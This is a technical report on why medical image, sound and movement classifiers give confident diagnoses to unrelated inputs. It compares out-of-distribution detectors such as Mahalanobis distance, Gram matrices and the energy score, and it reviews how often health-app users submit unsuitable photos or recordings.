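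Temperature scaling also doesn't stop confidence from growing as the input gets larger. In the invented tremor classifier, *T* = 2 lowers the walker's probability of Parkinson's from 99.995% to 99.3%, but a movement twice as large raises it to 99.998%. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any fixed temperature, and that an option to reject uncertain inputs won't catch these cases, because the network gives them high confidence.

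A more basic problem would remain even without runaway confidence, because calibration describes only an average over the data on which developers measure it. Two skin classifiers could give identical outputs for every dermatoscope image, but one might give faces a confidence of 15% and the other 99%. They would be equally well calibrated on HAM10000, and no test on that dataset could tell them apart.

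A classifier's calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 90% and is right on 90% of valid images. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are faces, it will be right on 810 of the 1,000, or 81%. If 500 are faces, it will be right on 45%. Developers could recalibrate for either mix if they knew it in advance, but the confidence would then be too low for valid images and still far too high for faces.

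Changing how a network behaves on unrelated inputs requires including some in its training. Hein and colleagues retrained their networks with added noise images, which they altered to make the networks as confident as possible. The target for these images was an even split between the labels. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers. It stayed at 76% on the photographs of CIFAR-100, which show other everyday things in a similar style. Accuracy on valid images didn't suffer. The theorem still applied to the retrained network, but noise images now had to be multiplied by a median of about 45, up from 8, for confidence to reach 99.9%.

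## How well unrelated inputs can be detected before diagnosis

Developers can't always retrain a classifier, and a regulator or app store checking someone else's model may be unable to. Park and colleagues therefore chose three out-of-distribution detectors that work with an already trained network and need no examples of unsuitable inputs. Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices, which use the network's internal features, caught nearly all the unrelated inputs in the team's tests, while the energy score, which uses only the logits, caught almost none.

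### Mahalanobis distance

A network computes similar features for images that share a label, so the training images of each label form a cluster. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster.

To set this up, a developer runs the training images through the network and records the features *f*(*x*) of each one. The developer then calculates the average features *μ_c* for each label *c*, and a single covariance matrix *Σ* for all labels. The matrix describes how widely each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. A new input *x* gets the score

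$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the input's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average of label *c*. The minus sign gives nearby inputs higher scores, and the maximum selects the nearest label. If even that label is too far away, the input counts as OOD.

The inverse matrix *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> scales the distance relative to the normal variation in each feature. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the average in the first feature has a squared distance of (10/10)² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 10 units from the average in the second has a squared distance of (10/1)² = 100 and is almost certainly foreign. Ordinary straight-line distance would treat the two inputs alike.

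The full method adds two steps. It takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, because early layers respond to simple features such as colours and edges that the last layers may discard. It also changes each input very slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to raise the scores of valid inputs more than those of others. With a CIFAR-10 network and pictures of house numbers as the unrelated inputs, a threshold on softmax confidence caught 32.5% of the unrelated pictures at 95% TPR, the plain version of the method caught 54.5%, and the version with both additions caught 96.4%.

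Park and colleagues had no OOD data for choosing the size of the change, so they used valid inputs that they had altered to mislead the classifier. The best size was zero for the skin and Parkinson's classifiers. They don't say how they weighted the layers.

### Gram matrices

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) describes a way to detect unrelated inputs by checking whether the activity in a classifier's layers fits the label it predicts. If a classifier labels a picture "vascular lesion", the activity should resemble that for the vascular lesions in its training data.

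Each layer of an image network has a number of channels, and each channel is a map of where in the image one feature occurs. Let *F_l* be a table for layer *l* with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix of order *p* is

$$G_l^{\,p} = \left(F_l^{\,p}\,(F_l^{\,p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the powers and roots apply to each number in the table separately. With *p* = 1, an entry of *G* is large when two features are strong in the same places. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activity, and Sastry and Oore use every order from 1 to 10.

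For each label, the developer records the lowest and highest value that each entry reaches on the training images. A new input first gets its label from the classifier in the usual way. The detector then compares each entry *v* with the range for that label:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

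If the training range is 2 to 10, a value of 7 has a deviation of 0, while a value of 15 and a value of 1 both have a deviation of 0.5. The detector adds up the deviations in each layer to get *δ_l*, divides by the average for that layer on valid data, and adds up the layers:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

The detector flags an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its total deviation from the expected ranges is large. These ranges are less reliable when they are based on few examples. HAM10000 has only 142 images of vascular lesions, so the range for that label could be too narrow, and the detector could reject valid images of these lesions.

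### The energy score

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps the level:

$$E(x) = -T\,\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

Here *z_i* is the logit for label *i*, *K* is the number of labels and *T* is a temperature, which Park and colleagues left at 1. Valid inputs should have low energy, so the detector scores each input by −*E* and rejects those that score too low.

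The seven logits from the earlier example, one 4 and six zeros, give a score of log(60.6), or about 4.1. If every logit drops by 8, the confidence stays at 90% but the score falls to −3.9. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 network, which was 100% confident on a valid picture and 99% confident on a house number. The scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data. It often does, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it, because adding the same number to every class score changes the energy but not the loss. In their tests with six sets of unrelated pictures, the energy score caught 67% of the pictures on average, compared with 49% for softmax confidence.

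### What the three detectors caught

Park and colleagues set each threshold to let through 95% of valid inputs and averaged results over five trials. The table shows the share of OOD inputs caught, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Classifier | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Face | 100% (99.98%) | 95.01% (98.20%) | 0% (80.45%) |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 | 99.83% (99.90%) | 95.14% (98.66%) | 5.06% (58.33%) |
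| Skin lesions | ISIC 2017 | 10.13% (58.21%) | 25.90% (81.14%) | 14.28% (76.20%) |
| Lung sounds | AudioSet | 97.96% (99.47%) | 96.55% (99.18%) | 8.12% (56.79%) |
| Lung sounds | Stethoscope | 45.60% (86.27%) | 41.77% (83.75%) | 7.29% (60.98%) |
| Parkinson's | MotionSense | 100% (99.86%) | 100% (99.94%) | 0% (58.71%) |
| Parkinson's | MHEALTH | 100% (100%) | 100% (99.99%) | 0% (41.41%) |
| Parkinson's | Kaggle Parkinson's | 98.00% (99.89%) | 98.96% (99.96%) | 70.00% (95.91%) |

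Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices would have rejected nearly every face photo, everyday sound and exercise recording that the classifiers diagnosed. Some of the samples are small. If MHEALTH supplied one recording for each of its ten people, a perfect result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%. But the pattern is the same for images, sound and movement, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

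It is unclear whether the detectors recognised skin or the type of camera. Every valid skin image came from a dermatoscope and every face and animal image came from an ordinary camera, so a detector could separate the two groups perfectly without recognising skin. Park and colleagues didn't test phone photographs of moles, which many app users would send, and the same detector might refuse those too.

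The weak results on ISIC 2017 are not necessarily failures. The classifier was right about 74% of these images, so a detector that refused most of them would be throwing away useful results. The recordings from the other stethoscope collection are more worrying. The classifier was right about only 2.10% of them, and the best detector let more than half through. (A mismatch in label codes may explain that accuracy, in which case letting them through would be less harmful.)

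Park and colleagues' figures show that Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices caught at least 98% of the Kaggle imitations of Parkinson's, although they write that the detectors did less well on all three near-OOD datasets, including this one.

### Why the energy score missed every face

The energy scores of the faces fell within the range of valid lesion images. Every face scored above the lowest 5% of valid images, and a typical face scored above about a fifth of them. The best accuracy any threshold could reach was 84.81%. If this accuracy weights valid and out-of-distribution inputs equally, as Sastry and Oore define it, a threshold that rejected every face would also reject at least 30% of the valid images.

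The score also gives a rough idea of how large the largest logit was, because with seven labels it is never lower than that logit and never more than log 7, or about 1.9, above it. The largest logit for a face was therefore about as large as for an ordinary lesion, though towards the low end. The classifier's confidence in its diagnoses of faces remains unknown.

For the Parkinson's classifier, the energy score may not measure unfamiliarity at all. Park and colleagues describe a network with a single output *z*, and with one term in the sum the formula becomes

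$$E(x) = -\log e^{z} = -z$$

The detector's score −*E* is then *z*, the logit that also determines the probability of Parkinson's. A healthy person resting quietly, with a logit of −3 and a 5% probability of Parkinson's, would get a low score and look unfamiliar, while someone with a logit of 3 would look familiar whatever the recording contained. The zeros for MotionSense and MHEALTH would mean only that the classifier never gave these people an unusually low probability of Parkinson's.

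This is an inference from the formula that Park and colleagues don't discuss, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with it. Valid recordings scored higher than the Kaggle imitations 95.91% of the time, yet the accuracy figures imply that the classifier labelled at least 26.67% of the imitations as Parkinson's. If the score is the logit and the cut-off is 50%, every valid recording that the classifier labelled as not Parkinson's scored below those imitations. Both figures can hold only if the classifier gave that label to at most about 15% of the valid recordings. With an accuracy of 82%, this would require at least two-thirds of the test recordings to come from patients. That is possible, since Park and colleagues don't report the proportion, but they may instead have calculated the energy differently.

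### Rankings that change from one dataset to the next

Mahalanobis distance is not always the best detector. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks: classifying cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The far-OOD data were also medical, such as images of bowel polyps for the surgical classifier and scans of the heart and abdomen for the brain classifier. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on these far-OOD data.

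| Detector | Tumour tissue | Gallbladder surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 90.9% | 51.5% | 100% |
| ODIN | 85.1% | 71.8% | 58.6% |
| Energy | 84.5% | 34.3% | 69.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 80.9% | 32.5% | 78.5% |

ODIN, which slightly alters the input and rescales the logits before computing confidence, ranked second of the 24 detectors on the surgical task and second from last on the brain scans. On the surgical task, 18 of the 24 scored below 50%, meaning they rated unrelated images as more familiar than valid ones.

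The classifier's labels partly explain this. It gave images of bowel polyps the label "No-Instrument" with higher scores than it gave valid frames. The label was right in a sense, since the images show no surgical instrument, but a detector that relies on the classifier's scores will then accept them as frames from a gallbladder operation. The classifier also labelled many robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs "Grasper", with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for its "Grasper" labels on valid frames.

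Mahalanobis distance over several layers performed clearly best, consistent with Park and colleagues' results. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because the method needs OOD examples to set the layer weights and much of its success comes from early layers that respond to differences in equipment and staining. It did much worse on tissue from the same scanner and institution that contained a different type of cell. This weakness matters for diseases the classifier has no label for, but much less for a photo of a face or a cat, which differs from a medical image in the basic features that early layers respond to.

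The same detector, Mahalanobis distance over several layers, can fail badly outside medicine. *RankOOD* (2025) includes results for a network trained on the 100 everyday classes of CIFAR-100. The detector had an AUROC of 98% for handwritten digits but 42% for photographs of places, where softmax confidence reached 79%. Everyday photographs share most of their colours and textures, so early layers do little to tell them apart. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer labels, which would make it easier to draw a boundary around their features.

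Small foreign objects are harder to detect than foreign images. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on skin images with a ruler in the frame and chest X-rays with a pacemaker. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, Mahalanobis distance caught 39% of the rulers and 10% of the pacemakers. PALM, a method that retrains the classifier so that images with the same label have similar features, caught over 99% of tissue images, which were far from the training data, but only 38% of the rulers and 21% of the pacemakers.

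Wagner and colleagues' method trains a small network to distinguish a new image from the training data and counts the training rounds needed, which should be fewer for an unusual image. It detected 60% of the images with rulers and 95% of the far out-of-distribution tissue images, though it isn't clear that software should reject a mole photo because it contains a ruler. The method takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image, which is a long wait for a mole assessment.

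Detectors that directly estimate how probable an image is can fail even when the unrelated images look very different from the valid ones. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested one such model, GLOW, with skin images as the valid data and other medical datasets as the unrelated (far-OOD) data. Its AUROC was 23.7%, which means it rated an unrelated image as more probable than a valid one about three times out of four. Their own detector adds noise to an image step by step and tracks how a trained model responds. A single version of it reached 100% on far-OOD data when the valid images came from a pneumonia dataset, and 70.7% when they came from a Covid-19 dataset.

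These benchmarks contain almost no everyday pictures. Gutbrod and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing medical classifiers on natural images, which they consider of limited relevance. Their criticism is reasonable for a hospital, where a wrong file is likely to be another scan. For an app that takes photographs from the public, pictures of pets and faces are a more relevant test than images of cataract surgery. A ranking from one setting may not hold in the other.

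### An "other" label or training on outliers

Developers who can retrain a classifier have more options. The simplest is to add an "other" label, but when the 2019 ISIC contest included one as its ninth answer, it was almost never used. An extra label can even cause a detector to treat unrelated images as valid, as happened with the "No-Instrument" label.

Another option is to train on outliers, a large and varied collection of unrelated inputs, without giving them a label of their own. Liu and colleagues add the following term to the usual training loss:

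$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{valid}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

A valid input adds to the loss only if its energy is above the limit *m*<sub>in</sub>, and an outlier adds to it only if its energy is below *m*<sub>out</sub>. Training therefore pushes the energies of the two groups apart. When a CIFAR-10 network was trained this way with web pictures as outliers, the share of unrelated pictures it accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, and its accuracy on valid pictures stayed about the same. So Park and colleagues' poor results apply to the energy score without this training. They left the training out because they wanted a method for networks that were already trained.

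The test pictures in that experiment showed textures, rooms, scenes and house numbers, and a huge collection of web pictures probably contains similar things. Medical results are more mixed. Abdi and colleagues compare several methods across four datasets. Two methods trained on artificial outliers had average far-OOD AUROCs of 75.2% and 76.8%, while another reached 97.9%. A method trained without artificial outliers scored 85.3%.

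The choice of outliers also depends on what the detector needs to catch. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) want to catch unknown diseases. They use patches from the edges of lesions as outliers because they consider plain background too easy to tell from disease. On tissue images, this reduced the share of unknown classes let through to 37.6%, from a previous best of 50.7%. Easy outliers may be good enough for a detector that only needs to reject portraits and pet photos.

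### A separate check of what the image shows

A developer can also leave the diagnostic classifier unchanged and build a small separate model for a simpler task, such as deciding whether a picture shows a retina. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical software company VUNO, tests this with 61,143 images. The researchers wrote formulas for 39 features of a picture, such as how round the bright area is, whether all four corners are dark and how smooth the texture is. A set of 100 decision trees uses these features to classify the picture as a standard retinal photograph or something else.

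The trees had an AUROC of 1.000, the same as an 18-layer neural network. With images reduced to an eighth of their width and height, the trees classified about 99.9% of the external test images correctly and took about 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the network on the same processor. But nearly all of the network's time was spent loading the model and the image. The remaining work took about 10 milliseconds for the network and 16 for the trees, so little of the sixfold advantage would remain on a server that keeps the model in memory.

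A detector with a perfect AUROC can still make errors at a fixed cut-off. At full resolution the AUROC was still 1.000, but the trees misclassified about 1.2% of the external images (roughly 180 of 15,234) with the cut-off fixed at 0.5.

A bigger limitation is that the non-retinal test images were mostly of kinds also found in the training data, including the wide-field retinal images, skin photographs and colonoscopy frames in the external test. The researchers list the same skin and colonoscopy collections for both training and external testing, although they state that they kept the external data out of training. Neither set included everyday scenes. Like a diagnostic classifier, the model has no way to flag an unfamiliar image and can only assign one of its two labels. No one has reported how it would label a photo of an orange on a black cloth, which would be round, smooth and reddish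 with dark corners, like a retinal photograph. The researchers also note that their data may not cover retinal photographs taken with a phone.

*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) combines a simple content check with a detector. MRI scans are grey, so the software first rejects any image whose red, green and blue values differ by an average of 20 or more. This stops most colour photographs but lets through X-rays and black-and-white portraits. It then rejects any remaining image with a Mahalanobis distance above 80, a confidence below 80% or an entropy above 1.0. If the entropy formula uses natural logarithms, the entropy rule rejects no images that the confidence rule would accept, because four probabilities with a largest value of at least 80% can't have an entropy above about 0.72.

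The combined check was right about 99 of 100 images, half of them MRI scans and half photographs, X-rays and other pictures. With only 50 unsuitable images, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. An image has to pass both stages, so the combined check must reject at least as many valid scans as either stage alone, but its reported error rates are puzzlingly too low for that. Gupta and Monga call the test preliminary and say it leaves out harder cases, such as CT scans of the brain and damaged MRI images.

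### What refusals cost

Every check also refuses some valid inputs, and when unrelated inputs are rare, valid ones can make up most of the refusals. Suppose an app receives 10,000 recordings, 3% of them unrelated, and its check refuses 95% of the unrelated recordings and 5% of the valid ones. It would refuse 285 of the 300 unrelated recordings and 485 of the 9,700 valid ones, so 63% of the 770 refused recordings would be valid.

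The check still does its job. The unrelated share of the recordings that reach the classifier falls from 3% to 0.16%, or 15 out of 9,230. Whether this is worth 485 mistaken refusals depends partly on how common unrelated inputs are. The 3% is only an assumption, and the balance changes quickly with it:

| Unrelated inputs in 10,000 | Unrelated inputs stopped | Valid inputs refused | Valid share of refusals |
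|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 300 | 285 | 485 | 63% |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |

Many valid inputs are refused because researchers compare detectors at a threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs, a convention no product has to follow. For faces, Park and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reached 99.96% accuracy at its best threshold, where the error rates for valid images and faces add up to 0.08%. If all 300 unrelated inputs resembled those faces, the check could stop practically all of them and refuse no more than about eight valid images. A developer would need some examples of unrelated inputs to find this threshold, but without them could still set the detector to accept 99% of valid inputs and then measure what gets past.

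Detectors could reject more valid inputs in real use, because the 5% rate applies only to valid inputs that resemble the developer's own data. With thresholds set to reject 5% of HAM10000 images, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 10% of ISIC 2017 images and the Gram detector rejected 26%. If the 9,700 valid inputs were like ISIC 2017, the Mahalanobis detector would reject about 980 of them and the Gram detector about 2,510. The Mahalanobis detector rejected 46% of lung sounds from the other stethoscope collection.

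Mistaken refusals may also affect the same people repeatedly. Park and colleagues point out that if developers train a skin classifier only on pale skin, the detector may refuse photographs of darker skin as out-of-distribution (OOD). Taking another picture would not help, and an average refusal rate of 5% would not reveal the problem.

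## What people actually submit to health apps

The example of 10,000 recordings assumed that 3% were unrelated to the app's purpose. For skin photos, the real share seems to be about 2%. Photos that are blurred or show healthy skin are much more common and cause different problems, so it matters which of these three kinds of photo a study counted.

### Photos without skin and photos of healthy skin

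*Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) used 36,509 photos that people in 146 countries took with Imagine, an app for tracking skin diseases. Up to 12 dermatologists looked at each photo and gave a diagnosis if they could. Otherwise, they marked it "no skin", "healthy skin" or "poor quality". Each photo got the label with the most votes.

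| Label | Photos | Share | Agreement between dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion | 22,337 | 61.2% | 0.84–0.86 |
| No skin | 726 | 2.0% | 0.92–0.93 |
| Healthy skin | 6,324 | 17.3% | 0.62–0.65 |
| Poor quality | 7,122 | 19.5% | 0.63–0.67 |

The last column gives the average F1 score between pairs of dermatologists, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed closely about which photos showed no skin, but much less about which showed healthy skin or were too poor in quality to use. The 2.0% figure for photos without skin is therefore more reliable than the other two shares of unsuitable photos, but this share varies even within one app. No skin was visible in 1.7% of the training photos and 2.7% of the test photos, while healthy skin made up 14.7% of the training photos and 24.5% of the test photos. Jalaboi and colleagues don't explain the differences.

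The dermatologists in this study reserved the "no skin" label for images irrelevant to dermatology, so a portrait would not usually have received it. They would probably have marked a clear face "healthy skin". The 102 faces in Park and colleagues' experiment are therefore closer to the "healthy skin" group (17.3% of photos) than to the "no skin" group (2.0%). Together, the two groups contain 7,050 photos (19.3%) that show nothing to diagnose.

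Many of the healthy-skin photos may have been deliberate. Users of Imagine were tracking a skin disease over time, and someone whose rash has cleared has a good reason to photograph the place where it was. An app that people open once, to ask about a new mole, might receive fewer such photos.

Because unrelated photos are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the photos an automatic check flags. Jalaboi and colleagues trained a small network to assign the same four labels. It recognised 76% of the test photos without skin and wrongly labelled only about 1% of the others "no skin", but those errors made up more than a quarter of all the photos it gave that label. Some of the mislabelled photos were probably poor-quality ones that an app should refuse anyway.

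Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, collected photos from adults in the United States who had just searched Google for a skin problem and agreed to donate pictures of it for research. Of 5,749 submissions, 118 (2.1%) were spam or showed no skin condition. That category should include healthy skin, so the comparable figure for Imagine is 19.3%, about nine times as high. Imagine's 2.0% figure does not count healthy skin.

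The donors differed from app users in ways that could explain the gap. Most of them had a recent complaint, and the website asked for a close-up, an angled view and a wider view. Only 6.4% of the people who clicked on the advertisement submitted photos, and those who did were probably more careful than someone trying out a free app. Ward and colleagues also counted submissions, each with up to three photos, rather than individual photos, so one irrelevant photo among two good ones might not appear in the total.

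Another count comes from a melanoma forum on Reddit, where people post pictures of their skin and ask strangers for an opinion. Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, downloaded 1,356 consecutive images and excluded 16 (1.2%) as non-clinical, but they don't describe those 16. They also excluded 34 medical images of kinds they didn't want to test: 26 taken after surgery, six taken through a dermatoscope and two of lesions inside the eye.

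Diseases the classifier has no label for can be a more common problem than any of these. The algorithm in that study, Model Dermatology, has 184 labels, and 17 of the 1,282 Reddit photos the team kept (1.3%) showed a disease outside the list. Among 340 photos patients took for a remote dermatology service in Chile, 35 (10.3%) did. The Reddit share is probably low because about 80% of the photos there showed growths, while the Chilean patients had a much wider range of complaints.

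### Photos of poor quality

In *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, Jiang, Flynn and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of photos sent to dermatologists. They found that about 10% to 40% of patients' photos were of low quality, depending on the study, compared with about 5% to 20% of photos taken by trained clinicians. Imagine's 19.5% falls within both ranges. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the general public takes more low-quality photos than the patient figures suggest, because several studies used young adults or parents photographing their children. Even in a study of university students, researchers had to exclude nearly 10% of the images.

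People may still send blurred photos after being taught how to take them. Reilly, Contstable and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, describe a trial in which 121 people who had been treated for melanoma received a tablet with a camera, an instructional video and training. Monthly messages reminded them to check their skin and photograph anything that worried them. A specialist nurse assessed the 188 photos they sent and rated 45 (24%) as in focus and 118 (63%) as blurred. The other 25 have no rating.

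A blurred photo can still be useful. The nurse settled 62 of the patients' concerns from the first photo and a phone call, but rated only 45 photos as in focus, so at least 17 of the 62 involved a photo not rated in focus. The phone call must have helped, and a classifier that receives only the photo lacks that information.

Automated quality filters can be much stricter than doctors. A panel of four dermatologists and a plastic surgeon did not reach a diagnosis for 24 of the Reddit photos, mostly because of blur. They agreed on a diagnosis for the other 1,282, using the photos and any available case history. Model Dermatology's quality filter rated 495 of those 1,282 (39%) as inadequate.

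There is a case for refusing inadequate photos, though, because the algorithm did worse on them. Its first answer was correct for 43.2% of the adequate photos and 32.9% of the inadequate ones, while six general physicians did about equally well on both. The algorithm's drop was larger for suspected cancers. With a threshold meant to miss few cancers, it flagged 74.1% of them in adequate photos and 52.6% in inadequate ones.

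A sharp photo isn't necessarily enough for a diagnosis. In Ward and colleagues' study, the sharpness of the photos had almost no relation to how confident the dermatologists were. A single dermatologist could suggest a diagnosis for only 59% of the submissions that came with no information about the person or the symptoms. The figure was 93% when contributors answered ten questions and three dermatologists looked at the photos, though the difference could reflect the answers, the extra dermatologists or both.

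### 1.7 million requests to one algorithm

Han, Cho and colleagues, in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (2025), analysed 1,691,032 requests that 371,757 people made to Model Dermatology between July 2022 and January 2025. A dataset this large should include many examples of even rare kinds of upload, but the number of unsuitable photos is unknown. The app warned users about low-quality photos, and the team included those photos in the analysis without reporting their number. Nobody can count the unsuitable photos now because the app, for privacy reasons, didn't store any images.

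The results report only the algorithm's answer to each request. If 2% of the photos showed no skin, as in Imagine, that would be about 34,000 requests, more than the 31,606 for which the algorithm's first answer was a cancer. The published totals would be the same whether unrelated photos accounted for many of those cancer answers or almost none.

Unrelated photos also affect the study's estimate of specificity, the share of people without cancer whom the algorithm correctly clears. The team had no final diagnoses, so it treated every cancer answer as a false alarm. Counting any cancer among the top three answers, this gave a specificity of 90.0%. A photo of a cat therefore lowers the estimate if one of its top three answers is a cancer, and raises it slightly if all three are harmless. The team says unfamiliar images probably reduce performance in real use, but it can't measure the effect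 from its data.

### Movement recorded all day

Park and colleagues' Parkinson's classifier was trained on people at rest, so a recording of a walk was unsuitable input. For a smartwatch worn all day, walking, cooking and typing are expected input, and the software has to distinguish them from symptoms. Since the wearer makes ordinary movements nearly all the time, it is more useful to measure how much of this movement the software misclassifies as disease than how often the wearer "submits" it.

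In 2021, Powers and colleagues, a team mostly from Apple, measured false positives from MM4PD, software that uses the motion sensors in an Apple Watch. For each minute, it estimates how much of the time the wearer probably had tremor or dyskinesia, the irregular, jerky movements that Parkinson's drugs often cause. The team followed 171 older people without Parkinson's for up to 12 months. A summary of the results on the US Food and Drug Administration's website (FDA, 2026) gives median false-positive rates of 0.25% for tremor and 2.0% for dyskinesia. Over a 14-hour day, that would be about two minutes of false tremor and 17 minutes of false dyskinesia.

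False readings vary widely between activities, which an average over the whole day doesn't show. Young, healthy volunteers got false tremor readings 8% of the time while brushing their teeth by hand and 2% of the time while playing a musical instrument. An earlier summary from 2022, reproduced on the Innolitics website, puts false dyskinesia at 1% during walking but describes the rate for playing the piano as high. A researcher at Washington University, commenting on Alzforum's *New Smartwatch Utility Tracks Parkinson’s Symptoms*, called the dyskinesia rates for playing an instrument, cycling and riding a bus unacceptably high. The bus itself may be shaking the wearer's arm. A pianist or a regular cyclist could get far more false readings than the median.

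The 2.0% may also be too low for new users. According to the 2022 summary, the team designed the dyskinesia detector using data that included recordings from the 171 people without Parkinson's, so it was in effect adjusted to their movements. *Commercial symptom monitoring devices in Parkinson's disease*, a review, criticises the published study for not explaining how the dyskinesia algorithm works. Reuters Health's *Smartwatch sensors promising for remote monitoring of Parkinson's* (2021) reports that Apple paid for the study and that most of its authors were current or former employees and shareholders. The tremor result is still plausible, since an independent detector has done nearly as well.

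That detector is the open-source one by Timmermans and colleagues, which falsely detected tremor in about 1% of windows for people without Parkinson's. They also report an overall specificity of 97%, which probably describes tremor-free periods in the patients. Martinez and colleagues found that two kinds of non-walking movement still caused false detections in their more recent method.

A false reading from MM4PD has different consequences from a wrong label in Park and colleagues' test. According to the FDA summary, the products based on MM4PD are for adults aged 45 or older who already have mild to moderate Parkinson's. A false reading could mislead a doctor about how well a drug is working, but the products aren't meant to diagnose the disease.

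### Sound recorded at home

The audio equivalent of Imagine's 2% would be the share of home cough, breath or stethoscope recordings that contain only speech, household noise or silence. The ICBHI recordings came from hospitals, and Park and colleagues chose their everyday sounds themselves, so neither source can provide this figure.

The photo figures are a poor substitute for a count of sound recordings, because patients can check a photo more easily than a sound file. Even a patient who plays the recording back may not know what a usable lung sound is like. Submissions with nothing to diagnose could well be more common for sound than for photos, but without a count this is a guess. A useful count would also separate recordings that contain no cough or breath from noisy recordings of a real cough or breath, which are more like blurred photos.

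### Deleted uploads and missing outcomes

Researchers often delete unsuitable uploads before they publish a dataset. Ward and colleagues removed the 118 submissions that were spam or showed no skin condition, 267 duplicates, and 331 that might have shown children or pornographic content, then released the remaining 5,033. They had good reasons, but a developer who tests a classifier on the released photos won't learn how it handles spam or photos that show no skin condition. Ward and colleagues did report how many of these they received. When researchers report only a dataset's final size, readers can't calculate the rate of unsuitable uploads.

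Records seldom show why someone sent an unsuitable photo either. In the melanoma trial, eight of the 69 people who submitted anything sent only a test image, and Reilly and colleagues don't say what those images showed. Someone trying out a new app on whatever is nearby knows what they photographed and probably won't believe a diagnosis of it. If many of Imagine's 726 photos without skin came from people experimenting, the 2% overstates the risk to users.

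Uploads also outnumber users. Model Dermatology received between four and five requests per user on average, and Han and colleagues say that people often repeat the test after a cancer result before going to a hospital. One person's cancer result could therefore appear in the log several times. The log doesn't record whether the person then saw a doctor, or what the doctor found, so it can't show whether an unsuitable photo led to an unnecessary appointment or a missed disease.

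The melanoma trial is an exception, because the nurse followed up each concern. In 109 cases the nurse asked for new photos, and in 61 of them the patient never sent any, which left about a quarter of all the concerns unresolved. These patients had already had melanoma, had been trained to use the app and had a nurse who phoned them. People using an anonymous app might be even less likely to try again.

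## What a product should do with an input it cannot read

When a check catches an unsuitable input, the product can refuse to give a result, ask for a new input, show the diagnosis with a warning, or pass the input to a person. Many products combine these, for example by asking for a second photo and sending the case to a doctor if that one fails too. The best response depends on what went wrong, since a new photo helps someone who sent a portrait by mistake but not someone whose disease is not among the classifier's labels.

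### A warning score beside the diagnosis

To test the warning, Park and colleagues converted the output of their Mahalanobis and Gram detectors into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. The name is confusing because the score measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and a familiar-looking mole can still get the wrong diagnosis.

Let *r* be the detector's raw score, with higher values for more familiar inputs. Let *τ* be the threshold that lets through 95% of valid inputs, and *r*<sub>max</sub> the highest score among valid inputs. The team's description then amounts to

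$$C = \begin{cases} 90 + 10\,\dfrac{r-\tau}{r_{\max}-\tau} & \text{if } r \ge \tau \\[2ex] \max\!\left(0,\; 90 - 90\,\dfrac{\tau-r}{r_{\max}-\tau}\right) & \text{if } r < \tau \end{cases}$$

If the accepted raw scores run from 50 to 70, an input with a raw score of 60 gets 95. An input at 45, just below the threshold, gets 67.5, and anything at 30 or lower gets 0.

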